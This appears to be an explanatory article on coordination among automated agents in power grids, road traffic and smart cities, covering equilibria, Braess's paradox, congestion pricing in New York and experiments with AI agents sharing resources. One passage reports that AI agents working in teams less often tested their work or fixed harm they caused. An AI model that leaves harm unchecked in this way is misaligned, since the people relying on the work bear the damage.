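# Individual and collective intelligence in power grids, automated traffic and smart cities

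## Agents, goals and shared infrastructure

Automated devices increasingly make the decisions that run power grids, road networks and city services. Navigation software picks a driver's route. A home charger picks when to charge an electric car, and the electronics connected to rooftop solar panels disconnect them from the grid when the voltage is too high or too low. In a smart city, many such devices exchange data and depend on the same roads and wires.

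An agent is a device, vehicle, program or organisation that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions to meet its own goal. Individual intelligence is how well one agent achieves its own goal. Collective intelligence is how well the agents together achieve the system goal, which is what the infrastructure as a whole must deliver, such as continuous power or moving traffic. Collective intelligence depends on how the agents interact as well as on how good each one is, so traffic in a city can be bad even when many vehicles use excellent route planners.

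Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, propose measuring collective intelligence by subtracting what a group's members could achieve on their own from what the group achieves, after accounting for resources such as energy and attention. They also suggest comparing how the same system performs under central direction and under local decisions. Neither measure requires the group to be an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, would call a group a collective agent only where treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. Some groups without a leader or common objectives meet this condition, but rush-hour traffic can flow well or badly whether or not it counts as a collective agent.

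### A car, a charger and an inverter

A car's navigation software might choose between two roads into town. Its goal is to get the people inside there as early as possible. It observes the car's position and reported speeds, some of them minutes old, but not the choices other cars are making at the same moment. On either road, the car takes up space and slightly slows the cars behind it.

The goal of a home charger connected to an empty car battery in the evening is to fill it cheaply by morning. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), which cover most new private chargers in Great Britain, require the device to be able to receive signals over a communications network and respond by changing the rate or time of charging. The signal may be a tariff that varies by time of day or, according to the *Guide to evscp regulations 2021 V2.1* (2022), an instruction from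 a service that manages chargers remotely to help balance the grid. The charger has access to the price and the state of the car. It typically has no information about the load on the cable under the street, which its own charging will increase, or about what the neighbours' chargers will do at the same hour.

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid carries. Its goal is to deliver that energy without damaging equipment, and it measures the voltage and frequency at its own connection. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Integration*, the usual rule for household inverters is to stay connected through small disturbances ("ride-through") and disconnect when a disturbance is unusually large or long. One house disconnecting does not affect anyone else, but in August 2016, after a transmission fault during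 the Blue Cut fire in southern California, so many inverters disconnected that the grid lost 1,200 megawatts of solar power, by the department's count.

### Frequency and voltage

Wires store almost no energy, so the supply of electricity has to match demand from moment to moment. The grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, shows whether they match. In a conventional power station, a heavy spinning turbine sets the frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the turbines slow and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand. The weight of the turbines resists these changes. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass, so the frequency changes faster on a grid with fewer turbines.

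Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). NESO, the system operator, is responsible for keeping the grid within safe limits from moment to moment. According to its *What is frequency?*, NESO has to keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of that figure and aims for within 0.2 hertz in normal conditions. Dyke reported in *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* that the frequency ranged from 49.66 to 50.23 hertz during a heatwave in June 2026. Both extremes were outside the normal band but inside the statutory one, and the lower was well above the 48.8 hertz at which customers could have lost supply.

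Voltage, the push that drives current through a wire, varies from place to place. NESO's *What is voltage?* gives an example of 403,000 volts in northern England and 399,000 in the south-east at the same moment. Operators correct the voltage with reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current system as electric and magnetic fields build and collapse. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage, but NESO's *Reactive power services* stresses that this must be done at the right locations.

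Inverters at opposite ends of a country measure essentially the same frequency and can react together without exchanging messages, while a voltage problem may be detectable only by nearby equipment. A local problem can still spread. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators, traces the loss of power across mainland Spain and Portugal to fast voltage rises and a cascade of generator disconnections in Spain.

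### Externality, equilibrium and feedback

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that an agent's own goal leaves out. Suppose two households share a cable and split its repair bill equally. Charging in the cheapest hour saves a household £2 but causes £3 of wear on the cable. Each household pays £1.50 of that, and the £1.50 its neighbour pays is the externality. A household that moves to the cheapest hour therefore gains 50p, whatever its neighbour does. Both households make the move, and each ends up £1 worse off than if neither had.

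That result is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. If agent $i$ chooses $a_i$, the others choose $a_{-i}$, and $u_i$ measures how well agent $i$ does, then $u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i})$ for every alternative $a_i'$ and every agent. An equilibrium is not necessarily good. Leonard and Levin point out that the only equilibria within reach may be worse than the best collective outcome, although they may still be better than what individuals could manage alone. There may also be several equilibria, as with driving, where everyone could keep to the left or everyone could keep to the right.

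Whether a system settles at an equilibrium depends on feedback, in which an action changes the conditions that the agent and others observe next. An inverter that lowers its output when frequency rises pushes the frequency back towards normal, but one that disconnects when frequency falls lowers it further and may trip the next inverter. Delayed feedback can also keep a system from settling. If a thousand drivers read an old report that one road is empty, they fill it, then all move to the other road after the next report.

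### Sifakis's account of autonomous systems

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis has tried to fit all such systems into one framework. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, describes an autonomous system as a set of agents that pursue individual goals while coordinating to achieve the goals of the whole, and lists transport networks, smart grids and smart cities among the applications. An earlier paper, *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018), presents the design problem as determining how agents with their own goals should behave so that their collective behaviour meets the global ones. This is difficult because the designer usually controls only the agents, while the global goals concern how the agents interact.

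He divides an agent's goals into two types. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, must hold all the time. A transient goal, such as parking or charging a battery to 80%, has an end point. Engineers make the same division in their requirements for whole systems. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a progress property requires that something good eventually happens. Either property is easy to meet alone; for example, a car can avoid all collisions by staying in the garage.

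To meet both, an agent needs a plan that allows for events outside its control. In the 2018 paper, Sifakis pictures the possible situations as points on a map, joined by the agent's own actions and by events that the environment may cause. A sound plan keeps the agent in a region that contains no bad situations, that no outside event can force it to leave, and from which its own actions can still reach the target. For example, a car nearing a junction controls its own braking but not whether another car pulls out, so it must keep to speeds at which it can still stop if the other car moves. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the distance the agent looks ahead, so in practice it searches only a short way. Agents are also part of each other's environments, so one car's actions are outside events for the car beside it.

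Guaranteeing that each agent behaves correctly does not guarantee that the group will. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each yields to the car on its right, no car hits another, but none of them ever moves. Sifakis warns that such deadlocks can occur even when each agent is safe on its own, and doubts that testing or formal proof can rule them out in systems of AI agents.

Which agents exist, where they are and what roles they hold can all change while the system is running. A charger joins the system when someone plugs in a car, and an inverter leaves when it disconnects. A moving car has new neighbours every few seconds. Vehicles that form a platoon, a closely spaced line behind a leader, take on duties that end when they leave it, and the first and last vehicles have special duties. A coordination rule written for a fixed list of participants can fail under any of these changes.

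### Why capable agents fail together

Agents can produce a bad collective result because their goals conflict, because they lack information, or because they interact harmfully even though their goals agree. It is useful to separate these causes because they need different remedies. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They call failures among agents with different goals "conflict" and failures among agents with the same goal "miscoordination", and they treat unevenly held information as a possible cause of either.

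The two households on one cable have conflicting goals. Both have all the relevant facts, and a smarter charger would only find the cheap hour more reliably. Hammond and colleagues note that conflict may worsen as agents become more capable. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) provides some experimental support: when the shared resource was scarce, using a mix of different AI models and letting agents learn from experience each increased overload, meaning demand above capacity. Fixing the conflict requires a price or rule that changes what each agent gains.

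The clearest evidence on missing information comes from a simulated clinic with a full calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of AI agents, one for each patient, with a single coordinator that served everyone. To succeed, they had to book an urgent patient in time and rebook anyone who lost a slot. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, teams running the model GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.8% of cases and the coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts arrived over two to five calls, the teams' success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's was 92.6%.

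More information does not always help, however. When teams using another model, Claude Opus 5, failed to book a patient in time in cases with scattered facts, at least one agent had ended up with every relevant fact 80% of the time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes populations that received only correct evidence and still left capacity idle. Agents that receive the same input respond with the same probabilities, so the evidence itself does not divide them among the options.

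Agents can interact harmfully even when they are not rivals and know the facts. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull left. When both models drove on the same simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and each had learned a convention that works when everyone follows it. This was a small test on models that are now old, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except in split-second decisions, which are common on roads and grids.

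Shared responsibility can do similar damage. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a single agent scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than a team. In teams, it was less common for any agent to test the work, discover harm and try to fix it. When the analysis accounted for this, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

### Central, local and layered control

Under centralised control, one unit gathers the observations and directs every agent. Under decentralised control, each agent acts on its own observations and perhaps on messages from its neighbours. Hierarchical control lies between the two, with an upper level setting targets or limits and lower levels choosing how to meet them.

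Sifakis considers a single central controller impractical for large systems because it has difficulty handling many agents, responds late and can bring down the whole system if it fails. Full decentralisation makes coordination harder and the group's behaviour less predictable. He concludes that the best architecture probably lies between these extremes, with some hierarchy. He offers no measurements for this engineering judgement, and it has exceptions on both sides. Leonard and Levin regard central direction as critical in air traffic control. They also describe decentralised networks in which sensors with nothing to compete for estimate a common signal as accurately as a central unit could, provided that every pair is linked, directly or through other sensors, and updates are frequent enough.

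Where requests do compete, local control has done worse in experiments. In another test by Paliskara and colleagues, AI agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 7% of the best possible value when they could not communicate and 30% when they could, while a single coordinator achieved 64%. The researchers then added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, though each user still had a separate agent. With this change, teams with four or eight users beat the single coordinator, but the largest teams, with sixteen, did not. A computing budget differs greatly from a power grid, but the result fits Sifakis's preference for a middle course and suggests that one layer of hierarchy may stop being enough as the number of users grows.

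Britain's grid already combines central instructions with responses by individual providers. NESO's control room asks generators to raise or lower their output as demand changes. It also keeps a service called Dynamic Containment in reserve for sudden faults. Providers of this service respond to a change in frequency within half a second.

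## Route choice and the cost of self-interest

Navigation software that looks only for the fastest trip leaves out an externality, the delay each car causes to the cars behind it. Traffic engineers measure how much this matters by comparing two ways of distributing the same cars over the same roads. The first is the user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route alone. It is also called the Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952. The second is the system optimum, which minimizes total travel time.

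Let $f_a$ be the flow of cars on road $a$ and $t_a(f_a)$ the time the road takes at that flow. At a user equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take the same time, and every unused route takes at least as long. The system optimum minimises total travel time,

$$S = \sum_a f_a\, t_a(f_a).$$

*Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that an equilibrium exists if travel times change smoothly with traffic and never fall as traffic grows. Real drivers only come near this equilibrium, since they have imperfect information and some care about more than time.

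### Pigou's two roads

The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers can take a wide road that always takes 1 hour, or a narrow one that takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of them use it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so nobody gains by avoiding it. At equilibrium everyone takes it, and every trip takes 1 hour.

If a planner assigned the routes, a share $x$ of drivers would spend $x$ hours and the rest would spend 1 hour, for an average of $x^2 + (1 - x)$ hours. This is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers would take 30 minutes and the other half would still take an hour. Nobody would be worse off, but the arrangement wouldn't last without enforcement, because any driver on the wide road could save almost half an hour by switching.

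### Braess's paradox

Self-interest can also cause a new road to make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the narrow road from B to End takes $T/100$ minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

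The city now opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver who reaches A can cross to B and be at End in 20 minutes instead of 45. Others do the same, and each driver who crosses uses both narrow roads instead of one. Once all 4,000 cross, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. A driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85 minutes, because that route still includes a narrow road carrying all 4,000 drivers. No driver gains by switching back, so everyone's trip stays 15 minutes longer than before the link opened.

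The link can still make the average trip slightly shorter than it was without the link. At the system optimum, 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 take each of the old routes. Trips take 45 minutes for drivers using the link and 67.5 minutes for the others, an average of 64.7 minutes. But selfish drivers will not stay on a 67.5-minute route when a 45-minute one is available.

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites research that found the same effect in internet traffic, city driving and power grids. On a grid, the paradox doesn't require selfish agents, because electricity follows physical laws.

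### How large the loss can be

The price of anarchy is the total cost when agents choose selfishly, divided by the lowest achievable total cost. In Pigou's example it is $1 \div 3/4 = 4/3$. With the Braess link it is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24.

If every road's travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 on any network, however large. The proof is short. Let $f$ be the equilibrium flows and $f^*$ the optimal ones. At equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route, so if travel times were frozen, moving the cars to the optimal pattern would save nothing:

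$$\sum_a f_a t_a(f_a) \le \sum_a f_a^* t_a(f_a).$$

The right-hand side exceeds the true optimal cost by the sum of $f_a^*[t_a(f_a) - t_a(f_a^*)]$. When $t_a = k_a f_a + b_a$, each term equals $k_a f_a^*(f_a - f_a^*)$. This is largest when $f_a^* = f_a/2$, so it is at most $k_a f_a^2/4$, which is no more than a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost. Therefore $S(f) \le S(f^*) + \tfrac14 S(f)$, which gives $S(f) \le \tfrac43 S(f^*)$.

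Delays on real roads rise more steeply. A formula that planners widely use, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, is

$$t = t_0\left[1 + 0.15\,(f/m)^4\right],$$

where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road and $m$ is the road's capacity. A trip takes 15% longer than on an empty road when traffic equals capacity, and 240% longer when traffic is twice capacity.

The guarantee weakens when delay rises more steeply with traffic. If Pigou's narrow road takes $x^4$ hours instead of $x$, the equilibrium trip is still 1 hour. At the optimum, a third of the drivers take the wide road, which cuts everyone else's trip to 12 minutes. The ratio of equilibrium to optimal average travel time is then about 2.15. With $x^{10}$ it is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases. The $x^4$ road already exceeds the limit of 2 that Carissimo and colleagues give for any delay that increases with traffic.

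These are worst cases, and a figure for a real city is harder to establish. Researchers can record how traffic flows, but they have to calculate the optimum from a model, because no city has ever operated at it. The ratio also depends on what the model includes. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, note that adding the same fixed delay to every route changes the ratio but not anyone's behaviour. For example, if all of Pigou's drivers must first spend an hour on an approach road, the averages become 2 hours and 1.75 hours, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.14, but the avoidable delay is still 15 minutes. In a case study of Zurich's network, they found that the same tolls could look much more or less efficient depending on how they compared one traveller's costs with another's. A city's price of anarchy therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices, and the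 minutes lost are usually easier to interpret.

### A toll equal to the delay a driver causes

One more car on a road adds its own travel time to the total, and it also slows each of the $f$ cars already there by $t'(f)$, the rate at which travel time rises with traffic:

$$\frac{d}{df}\bigl[f\,t(f)\bigr] = t(f) + f\,t'(f).$$

A driver on a road with flow $f$ already bears the travel time $t(f)$, but not the delay $f\,t'(f)$ they add for other drivers. A toll equal to that delay, converted to money, makes them bear both. If every driver pays this toll on every road, the route with the lowest combined time and toll for the driver is also the one that adds least to total travel time, so the equilibrium coincides with the optimum.

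On Pigou's narrow road, $t'(x) = 1$ and the optimal flow is $x = 1/2$, so the toll is worth half an hour, or £10 if an hour is worth £20. Travel time plus toll on the narrow road is then $x + 1/2$ hours, which equals the wide road's 1 hour exactly when half the drivers take the narrow road. With the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the toll is four times the driver's own congestion delay. A road that takes 20 minutes when empty takes 23 minutes at capacity, so each driver loses 3 minutes to congestion and adds a total of 12 minutes to other people's journeys.

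The toll alone leaves Pigou's drivers no better off. Those on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour to them, while those on the wide road still drive for an hour. The whole saving, worth an average of 15 minutes per driver, goes to whoever collects the toll. Whether drivers end up better off depends on how the revenue is used.

The result also assumes that every road has a toll that varies with traffic, that drivers value time equally and that the number of trips is fixed. Cities usually charge a flat fee at a few places. Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026), in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, studied the resulting loss, counting delay and the inconvenience of arriving early or late. They proved that in many realistic conditions, a flat toll set to raise the most revenue keeps the combined cost to travellers and the city within twice the achievable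 minimum. The guarantee can fail where public transport is much less attractive than driving. In their numerical results, the excess over the minimum was usually at most 8–25%, and it was under 1% for conditions matching New York's present toll.

### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during peak hours, and 75% less overnight. Taxi and ride-hail passengers instead pay $0.75 and $1.50 per trip, respectively. Two highways along the edge of the zone are exempt.

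Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to a toll, so Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities. Average weekday peak speeds in the zone rose 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. They attributed a 15% increase to the toll, because traffic in most cities was also faster that winter.

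The estimated effect is smaller with more data. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimate it at 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster. The effect on whole trips into the zone is smaller because much of each trip takes place outside it, and their estimate of that effect fell from about 8% to 3.7%.

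Traffic on the surrounding roads generally sped up, although economists had been unsure whether drivers avoiding the toll would clog them. Cars bound for the zone use these roads to get there, and the 2026 study estimates that speeds rose by 6.4% on the roads that carry the most zone-bound traffic and by 1–1.5% on highways and main roads that carry little of it. According to Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs*, the team estimated savings of 83,000 hours a week on trips into the zone and at least 461,000 hours on trips that never enter it. The outside trips save more in total because there are at least 100 times as many of them as trips into the zone, though each is only eight seconds shorter on average.

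Such gains are possible because a small change in traffic can have a large effect on a road near its capacity. In the 2025 study, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel, because the bridge had been at a point where each additional vehicle caused more delay.

Simpler measures give a less clear picture. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, counts 11% fewer vehicles entering than it would have expected from earlier years. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) shows no rebound: weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same months of 2025. But the city's yellow-taxi speed measure fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. This is consistent with Cook and colleagues, because traffic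 can be slower than last year and still faster than it would have been without a toll. Only a comparison with other places can reveal the difference, and the result depends on which places are compared. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) compares streets within Manhattan and estimates a 40% drop in traffic, though it allows that the true effect may be nearer 20%. If drivers shifted to the untolled streets in the comparison, the 40% estimate would be too high.

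There is some evidence of benefits beyond driving. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares emergencies on either side of 60th Street and concludes that the toll cut ambulance travel times by 63–70 seconds. Cleaner air is more doubtful. Mass Transit's *NYC marks one year of congestion pricing with faster travel* (2026) mentions a Cornell study that found a 22% fall in particle pollution, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable change. Warren (2026) reports in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department also found little change.

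New York's results are good evidence that charging for delay reduces it, but weaker evidence about route choice. Carissimo and colleagues argue that road pricing succeeds mainly by reducing the number of trips, especially where public transport is good, and a fee for entering a zone does little to sort drivers among the routes inside it. Pigou's example holds the number of trips fixed, so the fall in traffic does not measure how close the remaining drivers are to a system optimum.

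### Is the toll fair?

The main objection is that a $9 fee is trivial for a rich driver and a burden for a poor one, and that many who pay it get little back. The time savings support the second claim. Trips into the zone became about three minutes faster on average, so a driver who makes one such trip pays $3 for each minute saved. Cook and colleagues (2026) found that most of the total benefit to drivers comes from untolled trips, because there are so many more of them.

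Supporters can reply that the revenue makes the policy fair. It exceeded $550 million in the first year and will help pay for station lifts, new signals, electric buses and an extension of the Second Avenue subway. Low-income residents get half off after their first ten trips in a month. The 2025 study also found that trips into the zone became 8–9% faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. These arguments are stronger for people who use public transport than for a low-paid worker who has to drive and who pays now for subway improvements that may take years.

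Opponents also expected the toll to push traffic and pollution into poorer areas such as the Bronx. Average speeds on Bronx roads fell by 2.5% in the first two months, but the 2026 study found little evidence of slowdowns anywhere in the region, and the health department found no increase in pollution near major highways outside the zone.

Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, argue that taxi passengers pay too little. A taxi trip probably causes about as much congestion as a trip in a private car, but the passenger pays only 75 cents. They consider this unfair, and they say it makes the toll less effective because private drivers are a minority of the traffic in the zone. The 2026 weekday counts fit their argument, with entries by cars, pickups and vans down 7% and entries by taxis and ride-hail cars up 2%. The theory behind the toll supports the obvious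 remedy, a higher charge per taxi trip.

The courts have so far left the toll in place. A federal appeals court rejected claims by two suburban counties that the toll is discriminatory and restricts the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's attempt to end the toll was still before the same court in late November 2026.

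### When some of the vehicles are automated

A toll changes what selfish drivers pay. With automated vehicles, owners or a regulator could instead change the objective used to choose the vehicles' routes.

Automation alone does not help, because a car that minimises its own passenger's travel time makes the same choice as a well-informed selfish driver. Better software only brings traffic closer to the user equilibrium. A fleet that maximises profit may choose differently. In *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) model ride-hail companies whose automated cars take the fastest route to a pickup, but which may send the cars along a different route once the customer is on board. They prove that such a system has an equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is good, and they use numerical experiments to study the effects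 on traffic.

Yi and Wei study altruistic cars, which choose the route that adds least to everyone's total travel time. Such a car behaves as if it were paying the toll $f\,t'(f)$. On Pigou's roads, even one altruistic car helps. If 10% of cars are altruistic, they take the wide road and spend an hour, as they would have anyway, while everyone else's trip falls to 54 minutes. On the Braess network, making 10% of cars altruistic cuts selfish drivers' trips from 80 minutes to 76 but lengthens the altruistic cars' trips to 83.

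Yi and Wei prove several general results for delay formulas like the Bureau of Public Roads formula. Altruistic cars never increase total travel time on networks where every route passes through the same junctions in the same order and drivers choose only among parallel roads between one junction and the next. They have no effect on total travel time where all routes take equally long when empty, because altruistic and selfish cars then rank the routes identically. On some other networks, where delay rises linearly with traffic, a small number of altruistic cars increases total travel time.

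A variation on the Braess network shows how this can happen. The two fixed roads now take 30 minutes instead of 45. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers cross and 1,000 take each old route, and every trip takes 60 minutes. A new direct road from Start to End always takes 75 minutes, so selfish drivers don't use it. An altruistic car also counts the delay it causes others. It calculates that it would add 120 minutes to the total by crossing and 90 by taking an old route, so it takes the direct road. But as altruistic cars leave, selfish drivers on the old routes switch to the crossing, where each one uses two narrow roads instead of one. The narrow roads stay as full as before, so the altruistic passengers travel 15 minutes longer without shortening anyone else's trip.

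| Altruistic share of cars | Selfish trip (minutes) | Altruistic trip (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | – | 60 |
| 10% | 60 | 75 | 61.5 |
| 25% | 60 | 75 | 63.8 |
| 35% | 52 | 75 | 60.1 |
| 40% | 48 | 75 | 58.8 |

When 25% of cars are altruistic, the old routes are empty, so no cars are left to refill the narrow roads, and each additional altruistic car lowers the average. The average falls below its starting point only once just over 35% of cars are altruistic.

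Putting the altruistic cars under one controller does not necessarily solve this. Yi and Wei prove that if delays grow at a steady or increasing rate with traffic, a controller that takes the human drivers' routes as given reaches the same equilibrium as cars choosing separately. To do better, the controller needs to anticipate how the drivers will respond. In the example above, a controller that did this would keep its cars off the direct road until it controlled just over 35% of the traffic. Up to that point, the average travel time would stay at 60 minutes.

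Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find a similar pattern in a model of a highway section where entering and leaving cars have to cross paths. Their controller moves first, anticipating that human drivers will respond selfishly. Total delay never rises as the automated share grows, because the controller can always send its cars where selfish drivers would have gone. However, delay stays flat over wide ranges of that share and falls only at certain thresholds.

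The minimum share of cooperative vehicles therefore depends on the network. It is practically zero on Pigou's roads and over a third in the example above. In one of Yi and Wei's simulations, on another version of the Braess network, total travel time rose until about 5% of cars were automated and then began to fall. A simple rule is also unlikely to work for all cities. Yi and Wei cite a proof by Brown and Marden that any scheme designed without knowledge of the network must make some networks worse if it improves others.

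Carissimo and colleagues tried to steer cars with information alone. In theory, this should fail when there are many fully rational drivers who each have little effect on traffic, because no recommendation can persuade them to take a slower route. The simulated cars, however, learned routes by trial and error. A recommender that could predict how they learned guided them to the system optimum on the Braess network by choosing the signals each car received while learning, without changing travel times or charging anyone. The method depends on the cars learning imperfectly, and the researchers expect it to fail with agents that reliably learn their own best routes.

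## Competition for scarce capacity

A charging station has a fixed number of places, so a car that arrives when it is full cannot charge, whereas an extra car on a busy road only slows the others a little. Parking lots and radio channels also have limited capacity. When N agents decide whether to use a resource with C places, each does best by using it when few others do and staying away when many do. Because they all decide at the same moment, each has to forecast the others' choices.

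### El Farol and the minority game

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated the problem with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. A hundred people decide independently whether to go, knowing only how many came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everyone trusts will be wrong, because all 100 people go if they expect fewer than 60, and nobody goes if they expect 60 or more.

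Arthur then simulated people who forecast differently, giving each a random handful of simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. Individuals kept changing rules, but about 40% of the rules in use forecast a crowd and 60% forecast room. If 70% had forecast a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would have come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then have proved more accurate, and more people would have used them and returned. Attendance still varied around its average, so the bar was too full in some weeks and had room in others. The result also depends on people having varied rules, because if every rule had predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would have gone every week.

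Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, reduced the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win, and more players win when the split is closer to even. Each player holds S strategies, tables that turn the last M results into a choice. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players do better than they would by choosing at random when the number of substantially different strategies, roughly $2^{M+1}$, is close to $NS$, the total number of strategies held by N players. For 101 players with two strategies each, this means a memory of about seven rounds. With a much shorter memory, many players hold the same strategy and crowd onto the same side.

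### One warning to fifty agents

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty AI agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose daily between two identical roads. A trip on either road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents using it, so an even split would have given everyone a 60-minute trip. When all the agents received the same daily message naming the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the busier road to avoid the crowd they expected on the other.

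This was not an equilibrium, because with 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Arthur's simulated bar-goers would have dropped a rule that failed every week. These agents could see their last five travel times, but none of the ten populations escaped this pattern in 100 rounds.

Human players did much better. Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes, whether they received the warning or only the previous day's travel times. Some people consistently took the emptier road and others avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

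The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to trips with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its trips under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70–75. However, agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20 agents that received travel times, giving five of them the warning instead lowered the average trip from 71 minutes to 65.

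### Seven cars and two chargers

The harm from agents acting together depends on how it is measured. Suppose seven cars compete for two chargers, and each independently tries to use one with probability $p = 2/7$. Let $A$ be the number that try. The mean is $Np = 2$, the variance is $Np(1-p) = 1.43$, and the probability of overload is

$$P(A > C) = 1 - \sum_{a=0}^{C} \binom{N}{a} p^a (1-p)^{N-a}.$$

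No car tries in 9.5% of rounds, one tries in 26.6% and two try in 31.9%, which leaves an overload in 32%.

If all seven cars run the same software on the same data, they either all go, again with probability 2/7, or all stay away. The mean is still 2, but the variance is 10. The chargers are overloaded slightly less often, in 29% of rounds, but each overload now involves all seven cars.

Most real systems lie between these cases. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, show that if every pair of decisions has correlation $\rho$, the variance is

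$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

Correlation does not always make overload more likely. In the example of the seven cars, perfect correlation multiplies the variance by seven but makes overload slightly less frequent. The table also includes cars that move in groups of three, three and one, with each group going with probability 2/7, and cars that take turns. Its figures are based on the assumption that two cars still charge when too many arrive.

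| How the cars decide | Variance | Rounds overloaded | Excess cars per overload | Chargers used per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1.43 | 32% | 1.4 | 1.54 |
| In groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 3.88 | 49% | 1.8 | 1.13 |
| As one bloc | 10 | 29% | 5 | 0.57 |
| By rota, two at a time | 0 | 0% | – | 2 |

The single bloc causes overload less often than separate decisions do, but it leaves far more cars without a charge. If an overload blows a fuse and nobody charges, separate cars still use 0.90 chargers per round on average, while the bloc never charges. A comparison also has to count idle capacity, because cars that never try to charge never cause an overload.

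### Johnson's experiment

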